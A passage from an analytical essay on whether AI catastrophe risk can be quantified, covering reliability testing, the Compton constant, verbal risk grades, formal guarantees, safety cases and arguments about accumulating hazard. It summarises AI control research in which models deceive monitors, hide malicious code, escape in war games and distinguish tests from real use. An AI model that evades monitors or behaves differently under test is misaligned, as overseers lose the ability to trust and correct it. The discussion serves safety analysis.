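The most direct way to support a number is to test the system repeatedly and count the failures. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, that the trials are independent, and that *n* of them pass without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be very unlikely, so we can look for the value of *p* at which its chance falls to 5 per cent:

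(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its chance of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1 in 100, and getting it down to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. The 95 per cent describes the method of testing. If the true chance of failure were above 3/*n*, fewer than one such series in twenty would be clean. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe enough, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the tests.

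An AI is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because engineers can copy it. If a trial takes a day, 10,000 copies could complete 3 million trials in 300 days. For a limit of one in a billion, the same number of copies would need about 820 years.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A test system exactly at that limit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 such systems running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

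Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could meet the aviation standard faster by repairing each fault as they found it. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, the program would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but the faults get rarer, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

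Another method is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the answer most of them give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Developers who ask several AIs to check each other's plans face the same difficulty, especially if they trained the AIs on similar data. If a plan called for an experiment with a deadly mechanism that none of the AIs knew about, they would all approve it.

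Butler and Finelli did find that people could test one kind of system in a reasonable time, a system that rarely receives an input but can process it quickly. If the system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing takes 16 days in total. An AGI might make momentous decisions about once a month. But its testers would need to simulate each decision realistically and tell almost at once whether the AI had decided well. Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

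In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what somebody should believe about a system that has run for *s* hours without a failure. If she started out regarding every failure rate as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

P(no failure for t more hours) = s/(s + t)

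A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For a 99.9 per cent chance, it would need to have run for 999,000 hours without failure. Someone with good reason to trust the system from the start could claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as the quality of the programmers' methods could make up so large a difference. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

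*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, even though the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing can still expose an unreliable system. If an AI fails within its first thousand trials, its failure rate is almost certainly far higher than one in a million.

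### Why unknown facts don't show up in trials

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use and that the testers recognise failures. The experiment case violates the first assumption. Even 3 million trials without a failure at ordinary energies put no limit on a danger that appears only at higher energies, which testers can't safely try.

Testers could instead let the AI work in a simulated laboratory, where disasters hurt nobody, but the programmers could build it only from the physics they know. It would lack the deadly mechanism, so the simulated experiment would end harmlessly every time.

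The simulation case violates the second assumption. Let *d* be the chance that a tester recognises a failure when one occurs. She will record a failure in a proportion *p* × *d* of the trials, so a clean record limits only that product:

p × d ≤ 3/n, and therefore p ≤ 3/(n × d)

A tester who notices one failure in ten needs ten times as many trials to support the same claim as a tester who notices every failure. If she notices none, the detection rate *d* is zero and the trials put no limit on the failure rate *p*. Suppose an AI runs 3 million simulations, all full of suffering, and the testers see nothing wrong. They would report a failure rate below one in a million when the true rate was 100 per cent.

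Testers also have to assume that the AI behaves in the tests as it will afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This ability matters less for the well-meaning AI in these two cases, which has nothing to hide, but testers can't assume that an AI means well.

People can also get numbers from theory or expert estimates, without running trials. But when the figure is very small, the chance of a flaw in the reasoning matters more than the figure itself, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders.

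### How people state the risk from AI

In May 2025, Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence before they release one, The Guardian reported in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He and his students at MIT define the "Compton constant" as the probability that such an AI escapes human control, and he wants each company to estimate it. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules. According to the newspaper, his own calculations gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

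The paper he wrote with Engels and others shows how one might calculate such a probability. They had language models play four games in which one player, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting away with something. In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious change in a program, and the Guard has to spot it. They rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games out of eleven.

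They then calculated how often a chain of AIs would succeed, in which a weak but trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still, and so on. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so they multiplied the links' chances of success. When the strongest AI was 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debates, where a judge who guessed would get 50 per cent. It succeeded 13.5 per cent of the time in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent in the programming game, and 9.4 per cent in a war game about an AI trying to escape from a company.

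The researchers acknowledge that these calculations are about games. They had to instruct the models to deceive, and their formulas treat each link as independent of the next. They propose using the method to estimate the Compton constant once the games are more realistic. Until then, estimates of it are mostly guesses, and those Engels and colleagues mention range from negligible to more than a half.

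The Compton constant also leaves a lot undefined. It applies to one round of supervision, so one would need to know how many rounds there will be. "Control" also needs a definition, since people might be able to switch an AI off but depend on it too much to do so. More importantly, neither of Christiano's cases involves a loss of control, because in both the AI does what its operators approved. A company could therefore correctly calculate a Compton constant of almost zero for an AI that then destroys the world in a physics experiment.

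#### Thresholds

Other researchers want to decide in advance how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for the most serious risks. Most of these thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. A typical one is that the model gives "meaningful uplift" to somebody making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that the phrase doesn't specify a number, so nobody can enforce it consistently. If a model raised an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one evaluator might call that a doubling and another negligible.

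*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that the developers' policies lacked a well-defined risk tolerance and a quantitative risk assessment to compare with it. Thresholds based on ability still have some merit, because developers can test whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, whereas the chance that somebody uses it to start a pandemic depends on criminals, police and vaccines.

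The frameworks can also exclude dangers that nobody understands. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's framework, which considered only catastrophes for which somebody could identify a causal pathway and describe a scenario that testers could simulate. This is a sensible way to avoid investigating every vague fear, but it excludes the experiment case by definition.

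#### Verbal grades

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards of July and September 2026 use the grades "very low" and "low". Readers can't tell from these words whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, or whether it grew at all, since the grades may refer to different dangers.

In 1951, the office of the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording.

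Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict a grade of "low" in a system card, because the card covers one model under the conditions Anthropic expects, while Hubinger's figure covers ten years and every company's future models. But readers could check whether the two are consistent only if the card also named an event, a period and a probability.

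Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can make a guess look precise. A figure of 3.7 per cent for the risk of extinction is hard to defend. A range, such as 1 to 20 per cent, would be more honest and would still commit a company to more than "low" does. People could also check the company's figures for smaller accidents, which happen often enough to count, although a good record on those would prove little about extinction.

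#### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter for companies that offer the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that follow it must estimate each serious risk and compare it with tiers they set beforehand. They should release a model only when all of these risks are acceptable.

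The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that a company has to set its tiers before it knows how its model will perform, so it can't quietly relax them as a launch approaches. But each company still chooses its own tiers, so two companies could assess identical models, reach identical estimates and make opposite decisions while both follow the code.

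The code doesn't require the estimates to be numerical either. According to Ziosi, who was a vice-chair in the drafting, and her colleagues, a company may give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but it may also write "moderate", or combine "unlikely" with "high" impact. If "unlikely" can mean anything from one in ten to one in a million, the same entry could describe both a model that nobody should release and one that few people would worry about.

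One of the code's rules is meant to allow for ignorance. It requires companies to leave a safety margin in case their tests missed something, their safeguards fail or the model becomes more capable after release. For example, a company that would tolerate a one-in-a-million risk might require an estimate below one in ten million. This margin is enough if the estimate is too low by up to a factor of ten. In the experiment case, the estimate might be too low by a factor of a million, and nobody would know how large a margin to leave. In the simulation case, no margin would be large enough, because the company has entered the harm as zero and multiplying zero by any margin still gives zero.

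## Claims that hold under stated assumptions: proofs and safety cases

Engineers can claim that a machine is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, instead of estimating a risk. For example, they can show that a lift's cable won't snap if the load stays below a tonne and the steel is as strong as it was in the supplier's tests. Passengers are still at risk if the steel is faulty, but an inspector can see which assumptions to check.

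Such a claim has the form "if A, then S", where A is the list of assumptions and S is the statement that the system is safe. Even a correct proof of the claim doesn't show that A is true. If an assumption is false, the system may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems that come with proofs of this kind. Each proof needs three things:

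- a world model, like those that Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses to predict the effects of its actions;
- a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes count as unacceptable;
- a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves through an open hall at 2 metres a second and needs one second and one metre to stop. The world model includes these figures and assumes that people walk no faster than 2 metres a second. The specification forbids the robot to hit anyone while it is moving. If the robot brakes whenever somebody comes within 3.5 metres, the verifier can prove that it meets the specification, because the robot and the person together cover at most 3 metres before it stops. The proof covers every possible route,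 which testing could never do. But it doesn't apply if somebody runs at the robot at 5 metres a second, because that is faster than the model assumes people can move.

As with the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, nobody has to understand how the AI works, and Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone can give enough confidence in a very capable AI. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade.

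### When the world model is wrong

In the experiment case, the world model might contain all known physics. Suppose the specification requires the chance of destroying the Earth to stay below one in a billion, and the verifier proves that the planned experiment meets this limit. Even if every line of the proof is correct, the experiment could still kill everyone through a mechanism that isn't in the model.

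Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a similar case involving computer memory in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell. But the cells hold their data as tiny electric charges and sit very close together. If the program accesses the cells on either side quickly enough, it disturbs the charge in the middle cell and changes the data there without writing to it. In 2015, researchers at Google used this "rowhammer" effect to take control of a computer's operating system.

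Known physics explains rowhammer. The proof would fail because it wrongly assumes that each memory cell stores its bit perfectly. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. One of their most ambitious proposals is to use only simplified models that have been proven sound, meaning that they allow for everything that could physically happen. Anyone who tried to prove that the model of a perfect memory cell is sound would have failed, and might have discovered rowhammer. The difficulty is that such proofs would take an immense amount of computation.

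When the physics is uncertain, the verifier can use several world models at once. Suppose one contains ordinary physics, and another adds a mechanism that makes the experiment deadly at energies higher than anyone has tried. If the designers give the second model a probability of one in a million, the calculated risk is also about one in a million, a thousand times the limit, so the verifier rejects the experiment. If they can't give it a probability, the verifier can require the experiment to be safe in both models, and it still rejects the experiment because the second model predicts deaths.

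This protects people only if the designers thought to include the deadly model. They could include every model that fits past observations, but then the verifier, like an extremely pessimistic agent, would never approve anything new. So they have to choose which unsupported possibilities to take seriously, and they cannot prove that they chose well.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that the specification can forbid the AI to create conditions in which physicists don't yet have good reason to trust their theories. This doesn't require anyone to list mechanisms, and it would stop the AI in the experiment case. It helps less with biology, because even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous. That also depends on how human cells are arranged, which somebody has to find out by observation.

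They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proven safe for *n* steps will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If an AI makes one decision a minute and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is about 99.9 per cent for a day but only 59 per cent for a year.

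They therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. But 365 one-day approvals add up to the same 59 per cent unless people improve the model between approvals. The formula also requires a value for ε, and in the experiment case nobody could supply one.

### When the specification leaves something out

In the simulation case, an AI tests a policy on millions of simulated people. Suppose that its world model is perfect. The specification forbids it to injure anyone, damage property or break into other computers, and the verifier proves that it will do none of these things. The proof holds in the real world too, but the simulated people starve, which the specification allows because it doesn't cover suffering inside computations.

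The definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as a starting point shows how this could happen. Each outcome in the model has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in that situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better one. If the model covers only the people outside the computer, who benefit from the policy, the outcome might score 0.9 against a default of 0.8, so by this definition the AI has harmed nobody.

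Adding the simulated people to the model might not be enough, because somebody also has to decide what score is normal for them. If all earlier simulations were equally miserable, that default might be 0.2, and another simulation that scored 0.2 would count as harmless because it would be no worse than usual.

People could also monitor the AI while it runs and switch to a safe backup when the world departs from the model. In the warehouse, this could mean slowing the robot down as soon as its sensors detect somebody running. In the experiment case, the disaster itself might be the first sign that the model was wrong. In the simulation case, monitoring would detect nothing because the model's predictions are correct.

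The highest specification on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale encodes everything humans might want in every context. If moral facts depend on what people would want after enough reflection, this specification would protect the simulated people whenever those facts require it. But if moral facts are independent of what humans want, even this specification could omit something that matters.

A cautious rule would be more practical. To follow Bensinger's policy of keeping well away from mindcrime, designers could ban every simulation that models a person above a certain level of detail. They would lose many harmless simulations and have to guess where to set the limit.

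The world model might break such a rule. To prove that an AI won't harm people, the verifier may have to predict how they will behave, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. Running one repeatedly might cause the suffering that the designers wanted to prevent. Listing what each person *might* do and proving the AI safe for every possibility would avoid this problem, though Dalrymple and colleagues propose it for a different reason. The warehouse model works this way, since it allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second and contains nothing that could have experiences.

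### How much of the world a proof can cover

Critics think that people can model only a small part of the world well enough for these proofs, and that the most serious dangers lie outside it. Engineers formally verified part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the parachute would open or that every transistor would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and computers and software account for roughly a fifth of the risk of failure. Even if verification had prevented every computer failure, about 40 per cent of the missions would still have failed.

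Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that checks DNA sequences and proves that the risk from making each one is below a set limit. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body contains about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take weeks to cause harm. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

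A buyer would also have to check that her machine matches the one described in the proof and has no faulty parts or hidden back doors. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, propose building larger systems from simple components, such as sensors and memory, that come with their own proofs and reveal any tampering. This would make cheating harder, but somebody would still have to trust the factory or inspect its work.

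Defenders can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing narrower tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and chips that work only in a permitted area. A synthesiser can block known pathogens by comparing each order with a list, so its designers don't need a model of the human body. But it would still make a deadly new virus that wasn't on the list.

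Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a good reply to the danger of an AI that plans to take over. It doesn't work for accidents, because an AI can cause a catastrophe without an accurate model of it, and the AI in the experiment case causes one because its model is inaccurate.

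Yudkowsky and Soares don't demand proof that a superintelligence will be good, because they think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. They think the world is heading for disaster, not just taking imperfect precautions.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has been paying for work on these tools through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

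ARIA revised the plan in November 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general AI systems had improved faster than ARIA expected, so it would stop funding specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools and spend the money on making the tools broader and more powerful. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become technical adviser. The programme now plans to apply its tools to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In September 2026, ARIA opened a new call for proposals and expected to fund a small number of projects from it.

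Cybersecurity suits formal proof much better than biology does. The world model mainly has to describe other computers, and a specification can be as definite as "nobody without the key can read this file". The switch to cybersecurity makes early success more likely, but it also moves the programme further from addressing dangers like those in the experiment and simulation cases.

### Safety cases

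A developer who can't prove that an AI is safe can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) notes that companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. "Safe enough" in that paper means much the same as "safe" in Guide 51. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI's real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should instead be a clear argument that others can check, ideally one showing that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit.

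The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and continues until there is evidence for each one. Suppose the main claim is that a laboratory's AI will not cause a catastrophe in the coming year. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can run only approved experiments | Engineers tried 1,000 times to get past the controls and failed | The AI may be better at this than the engineers |
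| No approved experiment is deadly | Similar events have happened in nature billions of times | The natural events may differ in some way that matters |
| The AI reports surprising results at once | It reported every false result that testers planted | It may have recognised the tests |

Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. They can answer it with more evidence, change the system so that the doubt no longer applies, or leave it open and count it as a remaining risk. As the second row shows, evidence from nature can count against dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas a formal proof covers only what is in its model.

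*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four forms the argument can take. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that other AIs with a good record have judged it safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also sketching safety cases for more advanced models. AISI wrote that developers of existing models could rely on tests showing that the models lacked the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, but that more capable models might need other arguments.

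Trustworthiness doesn't help in the experiment case, because the AI already means well. Controls help only if the people who set them know what to block or block everything unfamiliar. The AI advisers may be as ignorant as everyone else. Inability is the most promising argument, because an AI without access to powerful equipment can't run the experiment, whether or not anybody knows it is deadly. That argument doesn't work in the simulation case, where the AI needs only a computer.

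Much of the work on AI safety cases concerns bad intentions. *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), by researchers from Apollo Research, the UK institute and elsewhere, is about AIs that hide their abilities and goals while pursuing their own aims. A developer could prove that an AI does none of this and still have no evidence about either of Christiano's cases.

#### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

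In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes what it wants to document before it trains a new model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and summarises OpenAI's document in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

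The plan covers the model's alignment, the barriers that contain it and the systems that monitor it. Staff record dissent as a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the project has already failed and explain why. This makes it easier to raise doubts without accusing a colleague of carelessness. OpenAI also wants to document the remaining risks. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the training, and Mowshowitz would give the board and the technical staff a veto too.

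*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required each model to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access to some internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims suit a safety case because evidence could show that they are false, but the well-meaning AIs in Christiano's two cases would satisfy all four.

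#### Dangers that are not on the list

Safety cases have missed dangers that could have been found. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. He found that people generally believed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that this belief had undermined the work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the older field of safety assurance, find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have produced.

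A danger that nobody has imagined is harder still to address. Mowshowitz worries about "the enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's plan, presumably because a list of risks can't include the ones its writers failed to think of. They could add an entry for "anything we have missed", but no particular test or measurement would cover it. The best response is an argument that works whatever the danger is. For example, OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. As long as that barrier holds, it prevents online attacks that nobody has imagined as well as familiar ones. The rule of running only experiments with close natural precedents works the same way.

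Barriers of this kind don't protect the simulated people, because their suffering takes place inside the computer. Their main hope is that a reader of the safety case will notice that it doesn't mention them. Publishing assumptions lets outsiders find mistakes, as Tegmark and Bostrom did when they saw that the collider reviews had ignored observer selection. But a writer who has never wondered whether a simulation can suffer won't list "simulations cannot suffer" as an assumption. Another engineer with the same training and moral views is unlikely to notice the omission. A philosopher or an animal-welfare campaigner might have a better chance.

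## Whether a remaining risk adds up to disaster

A safety case covers a stated use, usually for a limited time. But once people have AGI, they may keep using it and building new versions for as long as there are people. A risk that is small in any one year could then add up to a large one. Some writers argue that any risk that never falls to zero makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

### Yampolskiy's argument

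In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can check the code of a noughts-and-crosses program and know that it is safe, but he thinks they can't do this for a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake, because they will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem.

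A forum post, *Designing for perpetual control*, quotes a comparison he made in 2024 with perpetual motion machines. An AI that keeps learning also keeps rewriting itself, so its makers would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that each new version is just as safe as the last. His argument comes to this:

1. An advanced AI has to stay safe for ever.
2. A single failure could destroy humanity.
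3. The chance of failure never reaches zero.
4. Therefore the AI will destroy humanity sooner or later.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of failure could shrink fast enough that the AI never fails. The comparison with perpetual motion doesn't support the conclusion either. The conservation of energy rules out a machine that runs for ever without fuel, but no known law prevents a risk from falling. The device Yampolskiy describes wouldn't be good enough, though. If every version had some risk and was only *as safe as* the last, the risk would never fall and disaster would eventually come, so each version would have to be safer than the one before.

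An article in Scientific American cites a later paper by Yampolskiy and concludes that none of the AI companies' efforts will make AGI safe. This may be true if "safe" means perfectly safe, but aircraft aren't perfectly safe either.

### How risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given period, if none has happened before. As in Plaut and colleagues' model, the chance of surviving several periods is the product of the chances of surviving each:

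P(survival for n periods) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero over longer periods. Yampolskiy's conclusion is correct in this case.

Now suppose that the risk is 1 per cent in the first decade, or about 0.1 per cent a year, but halves every decade after that. The risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, which add up to 2 per cent. The chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent, even though there is some risk in every decade.

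A falling risk isn't always enough. The table compares four possibilities that start at about the same level.

| Hazard rate | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1% in the first decade, halving every decade | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| The same, but never below 0.01% a decade | 98% | 97% | 89% | 0 |
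| 1% in the first decade, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |

If no period has a 100 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the risks of all the periods add up to a finite number.

To see why, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), the chance of surviving *n* periods is at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite, the risks from some period onwards add up to less than a half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so people who reach that period have at least an even chance of surviving everything after it. People also have some chance of reaching that period, because only a finite number of periods come before it and none is certain to kill them.

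Yampolskiy's third premise is that every risk in the series is above zero. He needs the stronger premise that the risks add up to infinity. Even then, disaster might be very far off. In the last row of the table, disaster is eventually certain, but the chance of surviving ten million years is still about 87 per cent.

#### When the same unknown fact matters every year

Ignorance can make a risk look constant when it isn't. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that none of the experiments an AI could run is deadly. If some are deadly, the AI has a 0.2 per cent chance of running one each year. The risk in the first year is 0.1 per cent, as in the first row of the table. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 57 per cent instead of 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is 50 per cent instead of zero.

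The difference arises because the laws of physics are the same every year. If no deadly experiment exists, the AI can run experiments forever without finding one. Applying today's risk estimate separately to every future year would treat one unknown fact as thousands of independent ones.

### An argument that the hazard can't fall

To save Yampolskiy's conclusion, someone would have to show that the hazard rate can't fall fast enough. Remmelt Ellen tries to show this in a LessWrong post, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, using an argument he learned from his mentor, Forrest Landry.

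Ellen considers machines that no longer need people. Their parts wear out, so they must make new ones, and no copy is perfect. Some variations will help the parts last or multiply, and those will become more common, even if no machine intends it. Machines also need different conditions from people. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and the finished hardware works well without oxygen or water. So Ellen expects evolution to favour machines that make the Earth unlivable for people.

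He argues that the machines couldn't prevent this by monitoring themselves, because they could measure and correct only a small part of their effects on the world, while evolution acts on all of them. Good intentions at the start would therefore make no difference in the long run.

A commenter called Mitchell agreed that this pressure exists but not that AIs must give in to it. Most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years, although beef would feed them. A civilisation of AIs might have a similar rule against exploiting the Earth. It might also have many safeguards that would all have to fail at once, making failure unlikely even over geological time. Another commenter thought an aligned AI could take over the job of making sure its successors were aligned too.

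Ellen replied that safeguards of this kind work in aircraft software because conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect, but an AI that keeps learning would change in ways its original safeguards weren't designed to handle. He added that nearly all the machines would have to remain restrained, because a few that stayed on Earth and multiplied would be enough to cause disaster.

His point about safeguards is serious, especially if they all rely on the same false belief about physics. The deadly experiment would then get past all of them, just as it would get past several AIs that shared the belief and checked each other's plans.

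The claim that evolution must overwhelm control is much weaker. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air, so a controller doesn't have to measure everything that affects what it controls. Machines might need to check only a few things, such as whether each new part matches an approved design and whether the air is still fit to breathe. Ellen doesn't estimate how often such checks would fail or show that the failure rate couldn't keep falling. One reader told him that he seemed to have asserted the main claim more than proved it.

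Mitchell thought that Ellen had at best shown that safety was impossible in practice, not that it was logically impossible. Ellen answered that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Ellen is right that restrictions don't require proof that disaster is certain, since a ten per cent chance of everyone dying would also be a strong reason for them.

A comment on *Designing for perpetual control* points out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same reasoning would apply to people without AI. They can invent things that destroy them, and they have no perpetual safety device. Never building AGI would remove one source of risk, but by this reasoning it wouldn't keep people safe forever.

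### How far the hazard would have to fall

Toby Ord uses "existential security" in *The Precipice* (2020) for a condition in which the risk to humanity's survival or future potential is low and stays low. He thinks humanity is far from it and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He attributes most of this risk to human activities, including AI. He estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 a century.

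In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much safer the future would have to be for reducing today's risk to be as valuable as Ord and others believe. He measures that value in centuries of human existence. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing one disaster gains little before another is likely to strike. People who think the risk is high therefore have a weaker case for reducing it unless they also expect it to fall soon.

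Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during a dangerous period and much lower afterwards. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting the present century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
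| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk then drops by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If that period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so the level of risk afterwards hardly matters.

Even if the risk stayed constant at 0.01 per cent a century, humanity would have zero chance of surviving for ever. It would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, however, and a risk that low would give it far longer to reduce the risk further.

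#### Reasons to expect a fall

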